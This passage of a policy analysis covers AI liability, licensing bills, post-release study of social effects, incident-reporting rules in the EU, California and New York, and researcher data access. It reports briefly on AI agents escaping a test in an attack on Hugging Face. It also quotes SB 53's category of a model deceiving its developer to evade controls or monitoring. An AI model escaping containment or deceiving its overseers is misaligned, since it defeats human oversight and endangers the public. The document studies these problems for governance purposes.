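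Liability works poorly for the largest risks because a company cannot lose more than it has. A precaution that lowers the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $500 million to society, but a company with only $50 billion to lose would value it at $50 million and might refuse to spend more. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but insurers may be unwilling to cover a catastrophe they cannot price.

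If a criminal uses a retrained open model in an attack, the victim may also be unable to prove which model it was, or that its developer should have foreseen the misuse. Licensing does not require such proof, because officials can act on the risk before anyone is harmed.

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI shows how liability can be used without a new law. One of its grounds is *public nuisance*, the old legal rule against unreasonably interfering with rights the whole public shares. The state could therefore challenge how a test on an unreleased model was conducted, which a release licence would not have covered. It also did not need to show that the attack met SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

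But California sued four months after the break-in, and a court may take years to decide whether AI agents that escape from a test count as a public nuisance. The state asked for penalties and an injunction. If it wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and the order might resemble the conditions of a licence. The order would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would write it without a technical agency's expertise.

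A country can use both licensing and liability. Drivers, for example, need a licence and can still be sued after a crash. Blumenthal and Hawley included both in their framework. Licensing can weaken liability if the law treats a licence as proof of reasonable care, because a company would then have little reason to do more than the agency required.

### Licensing proposals in December 2026

In early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union required developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. Among the major powers, China's filing system came closest to a licensing requirement. President Trump's June order on testing explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing, but Conner thought the order amounted to licensing in practice.

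A bipartisan American bill in July would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power would resemble withdrawing a licence, except that developers would not have to apply for one first. Most developers would face no delay, but officials would need to recognise the emergency in time, and the shutdown would not reach copies outside the company's control.

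The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the same day, would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, none of which requires developers to seek permission. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the duties would vary with the size of the developer.

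Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed something closer to licensing. Under the terms that Rozen reported in September, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike a licensing system, this plan would not require developers to get approval before each release. That difference matters most when the agency is short of staff, because a backlog would delay releases under licensing but not under this plan.

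The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or what "reasonable" meant. Stan reported that Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

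The Democrats' victory in November may help supporters of stricter rules, and WilmerHale expected more congressional investigations of AI companies in 2027. A new law is less likely, because Trump said in September that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign one. If he vetoed a licensing bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

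## Studying effects on society after release

A regulator could test a model for months before licensing it and still not know how it would affect schools, jobs or elections. Those effects depend on how many people use the model and what they use it for, as Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021. To study them, researchers need evidence from real use, and AI companies hold much of that evidence.

### How use changes the effect

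In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practise maths. Some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In a later exam without chatbots, students who had used the ordinary one scored 17% lower than those who had only books, while the hint-giving version did little or no harm. Both chatbots ran on the same model, so no one could have predicted the difference from a test of GPT-4's mathematical ability.

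Elections raise a similar problem. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with 19 language models and measured how much their opinions changed. Researchers can run such an experiment before releasing a model, but to estimate the effect on an election, they would also need to know how many undecided voters have these conversations and whether any change in opinion lasts until polling day.

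### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Sudden or serious harm, and how it happened | Slow or widespread harm; harm that nobody connects with AI |
| Usage data | How many people do what with a product | What happens to them afterwards; their use of other products |
| Surveys | People's experiences, including those of non-users | Habits people forget or hide; cause and effect |
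| Outside research using systems or records | Effects measured against a comparison group | Anything the holder of the data withholds |

Research on jobs shows why one kind of evidence is rarely enough. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records to show that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to government records and found almost no effect on pay or hours through 2024. Both findings could be right, since an average across all workers can hide a loss among young ones. Neither team had the chatbot companies' records, so they had to rely on estimates of exposure or on what workers told them.

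Outside researchers can sometimes study these effects without the companies' data. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted posts on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen by about 25% compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. The comparison makes it more likely that ChatGPT caused the fall. The fall also suggests harm to people who never used the chatbot, because they lost answers they could have read for free.

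Cause and effect are harder to separate in mental health. In 2025 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had about 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

### O'Reilly's proposal: accounts for AI

Tim O'Reilly, the publisher who co-wrote the plan for a national registry, wanted a regular supply of such evidence. In June 2023, *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that AI companies disclose the metrics they themselves use to run their systems, improve them and prevent misuse.

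O'Reilly took financial accounting as his model. Medieval merchants developed bookkeeping to manage their own ventures, and governments made a version of it compulsory much later. In the United States, an independent board writes detailed accounting standards, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to follow them, and auditors check the results. If the rules only required companies to describe their finances truthfully, investors could not compare one company with another. O'Reilly thought AI companies' promises to "avoid unfair bias" were also too general to allow comparison.

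Under O'Reilly's plan, companies would first agree on a common set of operating measures and report them to regulators and the public. As good practice emerged, regulators would make the best measures compulsory, supported by a standards body and auditors. The plan would include much smaller firms than financial reporting does. He thought some information should appear more often than every quarter. He also endorsed the safety researcher Heather Frase's suggestion of a public ledger of incidents involving language models.

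A company might report, for example, the share of conversations its filters block, the number of accounts it bans for fraud, and how long it takes to fix a known fault. These figures already exist, so collecting them would take little work. Officials would also learn what managers track, which may not be clear from a safety policy.

The analogy with accounting is weaker for effects on society. Accountants can add up a company's sales and debts in one currency, but there is no common unit for lost learning and lost jobs. Companies also measure what they need to manage, such as how often customers return, and have little reason to count harm to people who are not their customers. O'Reilly acknowledged part of this, citing Arvind Narayanan's view that harms to society need to be studied over a longer period and measured more broadly than companies usually do. O'Reilly's proposal would therefore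 supply some of the data for studying social effects, and outsiders would have to do the rest of the work.

O'Reilly went on to direct the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, which aims to develop a set of "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". The project has turned to securities law as one way to do this. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argued for more detailed disclosure of AI risks in corporate filings as companies come to depend more on AI. Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, looked to the rules on cybersecurity, under which listed American companies must disclose an attack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. In July 2026 the non-profit Partnership on AI published a draft for testing, *AI Disclosure Recommendations*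 (2026), which includes a section on metrics and targets. Such AI disclosure is voluntary so far, and investors mainly want to know about risks to the company.

### What counts as an incident

Legislators have done more about incidents than about routine measures. An *incident report* is a notice to an authority about harm, or sometimes a near miss, involving an AI system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions that determine when a company has to send one.

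The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already happened. The AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

California's definition is narrower in most respects. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

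1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

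Only the fourth can cover a near miss. New York adopted the same definition.

Suppose a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. The developer might have to report the death in the EU if the conversations contributed to it, but probably not in California, because nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it, and a single death is far below the state law's threshold for catastrophe.

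The definition also left doubt about whether the attack on Hugging Face qualified. A state official had said that it fell below the threshold, but the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considered it unclear whether any incident of the past year had qualified, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The attack injured no one, so the answer would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much this had raised the risk of a catastrophe. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration recommended broader incident reporting in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The next month, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk to a single death or serious injury and require companies to disclose losses of control.

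Even the broader definitions fit sudden events better than gradual ones. If a chatbot harms a student's education, the harm can't be traced to a single day's homework. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found that current frameworks systematically miss incidents, and proposed "tolerance-based monitoring" for ongoing harms. For instance, officials might decide in advance how large a fall in unaided exam results they would accept, and investigate any larger fall. This requires regular measurement, which incident reports cannot replace.

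### Who reports, and how fast

| | EU, models with systemic risk | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The developer | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | The same |
| Normal deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer decides, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
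| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish | Anonymous yearly summary from January 2027 | Anonymous yearly summary from January 2028 |

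*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the AI Act sets no number of days for developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Companies that sign the code of practice accept deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The Act sets similar deadlines for makers of high-risk products, and a 2026 amendment has some of them report directly to the AI Office instead of through national governments.

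When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. If the attack had qualified and both state laws had applied, California would have required a report by 4 August and New York by 23 July at the latest. New York's deadline might have been earlier because the text published by the New York State Senate also counts the 72 hours from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and a security tool had raised an alert in June. This wording gives a company less reason to delay concluding that one occurred.

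Companies cannot report incidents they don't notice, and automated monitoring misses many. Sidhu and colleagues cited a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. California and New York both let members of the public report incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for these reports. But members of the public rarely know how much compute a developer used or whether its engineers lost control of a model, so few could tell whether what they saw counts as a reportable incident.

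Reports of near misses with AI would give officials more to learn from, but they would also strain agencies that already have few specialists. Aviation has long collected such reports, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted that limited immunity from enforcement encourages people in the industry to report voluntarily. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

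### Who investigates and what the public learns

California's form requires only the date, the developer's reasons for thinking the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York's form requires the same, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU's code requires much more. A draft quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) required signatories to reconstruct the chain of events and analyse the root cause, and the final version kept both.

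The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. SB 53 did not create an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents and publishes its findings on the cause. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September, after the Hugging Face attack, and served OpenAI with a subpoena. A prosecutor can compel answers, but a company that may end up in court has reason to say as little as it can.

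Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in California and, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, in New York. The yearly summaries may not reveal much more, because so few companies train models above the threshold that a detailed account of an incident could identify the developer. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that no one has a mandate to combine or publish them.

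As a result, nobody outside these governments knows how many incidents developers have reported. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The governor's office cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments, but it did not say that companies had reported any of them under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, described the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy and argued that California still needed to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents.

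Available counts of AI incidents come from public databases, which depend on news stories and volunteers. Stanford's AI Index used one of these databases to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The increase may mean AI became more dangerous, but people also used it more that year and journalists wrote about it more.

### What drug safety teaches about counting

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. In the United States, drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, while doctors and patients report voluntarily. A 2006 review of 37 studies of such systems, by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, found that in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Doctors may not report a side effect because they are busy or don't suspect the drug.

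A count of reports also lacks a *denominator*, the number of people who used the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two chatbots produce these reports of serious harm:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 60 | 30 |
| Users | 200 million | 10 million |
| Reports per million users | 0.3 | 3 |
| Share of cases that people report | 5% | 50% |
| Estimated cases per million users | 6 | 6 |

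Chatbot A looks twice as dangerous from the reports alone. Dividing by the number of users makes B look ten times as dangerous. But if newspapers have written a great deal about B, people may report far more of its cases, and the two could be equally risky:

cases per user = reports ÷ (share reported × users)

An agency that receives only incident reports knows how many incidents were reported, but not how many people use the chatbot or what share of incidents get reported. The company can supply the number of users, and researchers may be able to survey a sample of them to estimate the share reported. They would then need a comparison group, since some of those users would have come to harm without a chatbot.

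In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A few dozen incident reports would not convey how large the problem could be. However, the estimate does not measure whether ChatGPT made these people's condition better or worse.

### OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT

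The most detailed company study of usage in 2025 was "How People Use ChatGPT", which Aaron Chatterji of OpenAI, David Deming of Harvard and colleagues published that September. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts, dating from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details, and language models then sorted one message from each conversation by topic and purpose. None of the researchers read users' messages.

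By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. The share of messages unrelated to paid work had risen from 53% to more than 70% in a year. Nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. About 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, but that is still about 340 million messages a week.

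The team left out users under 18, people who had opted out of having their conversations used for training, and business accounts. The study therefore has no data on teenagers, who are central to the debates on schools and mental health, and it probably understates use at work.

Chatterji and colleagues published their sorting instructions and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. Outsiders can repeat that test, but they cannot draw their own sample from ChatGPT's records, check how often the software mislabelled the messages there, or ask about a subject OpenAI chose not to study. Mislabelling matters most for rare topics. If the software wrongly placed 1% of all other messages under relationships and personal reflection, about half of the messages in that category would be errors.

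Even when a company shares data in good faith, someone needs to check it. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its American users. An Italian researcher, Fabio Giglietto, had noticed that its figures did not match those Facebook had published elsewhere.

### Legal protection for independent researchers

A researcher without a company's data can still test its public product, but this carries risks. Terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and the company can close the researcher's account. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films. Researchers also worry about American laws against unauthorised computer access and against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.

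In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who acted in good faith and followed rules for disclosing what they found. Under a *legal safe harbour*, companies would promise not to sue them. Under a *technical safe harbour*, companies would not suspend their accounts, and an independent body could help decide who qualified. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed a letter supporting the idea.

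One objection is that criminals could call themselves researchers. The proposal partly addresses this by basing protection on conduct rather than job title, so someone who published a working attack before telling the company would lose protection. Deciding quickly which accounts to restore is harder, because a genuine test for dangerous answers looks much like misuse until someone asks the user about it.

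Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law on digital locks. The office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control of their own services. This suggests that changing copyright law would not be enough.

### Laws that require access to data

Legal protection lets researchers test a product, but not see how millions of other people use it. For that, they need records that the company shares voluntarily or because a law requires it. Blumenthal and Hawley included such a duty in their 2023 framework, and Senator Chris Coons and others proposed a broader one for social media companies in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. That bill, which Congress did not pass, would have let researchers apply to the National Science Foundation and required companies to supply data for approved projects.

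The EU imposes such a duty on the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers who want internal data apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show they can keep the data secure. The project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as effects on elections or mental health. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. That December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

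The law was written for platforms rather than AI models. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. But a developer that sells its model only to other businesses could affect as many people without running a large platform. A duty on AI developers would have to cover those businesses too, since they often hold the records of what users did.

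### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and employers, so conversation records are more sensitive than most social media posts. Even with names removed, a description of a rare disease and a small town may identify someone. Sidhu and colleagues cited research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from data that a company has pseudonymised or combined.

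One solution is to leave the records with the organizations that hold them, as the FDA's Sentinel system does when it studies drug side effects. The agency sends a question to insurers and hospitals, which run the analysis on their own records and return only totals. These totals include how many people took the drug, which voluntary reports don't show. An AI regulator could send the same question to several developers, though it would need to inspect them occasionally to confirm that they had run the analysis properly.

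*Differential privacy* adds random noise to published results. It limits how much any one person's records can affect what an outsider sees:

P(result with the person's records) ≤ e^ε × P(result without them)

A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. With ε = 0.1, a simple count of users would typically be off by about ten. That hardly matters for a count of 10,000 but makes a count of five useless, so the method is much better for measuring common uses of AI than rare harms.

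To study rare harms, researchers may have to read individual conversations. They could work in a secure room or on a monitored computer, take away only approved totals, and face penalties for trying to identify anyone. Users could also donate their own conversations, as WildChat's users did. Donation respects users' wishes, but people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to think of donating.

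Companies also have secrets to protect, since rivals could learn from detailed usage figures which features attract customers and which markets are growing. A regulator could receive the exact numbers in confidence and publish only ranges, or wait six months before publishing the exact numbers. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that fears for its trade secrets can ask the regulator to change a data request, but it must propose another way to give researchers what they need. The regulator then decides, so the company cannot end a study just by calling the data confidential.
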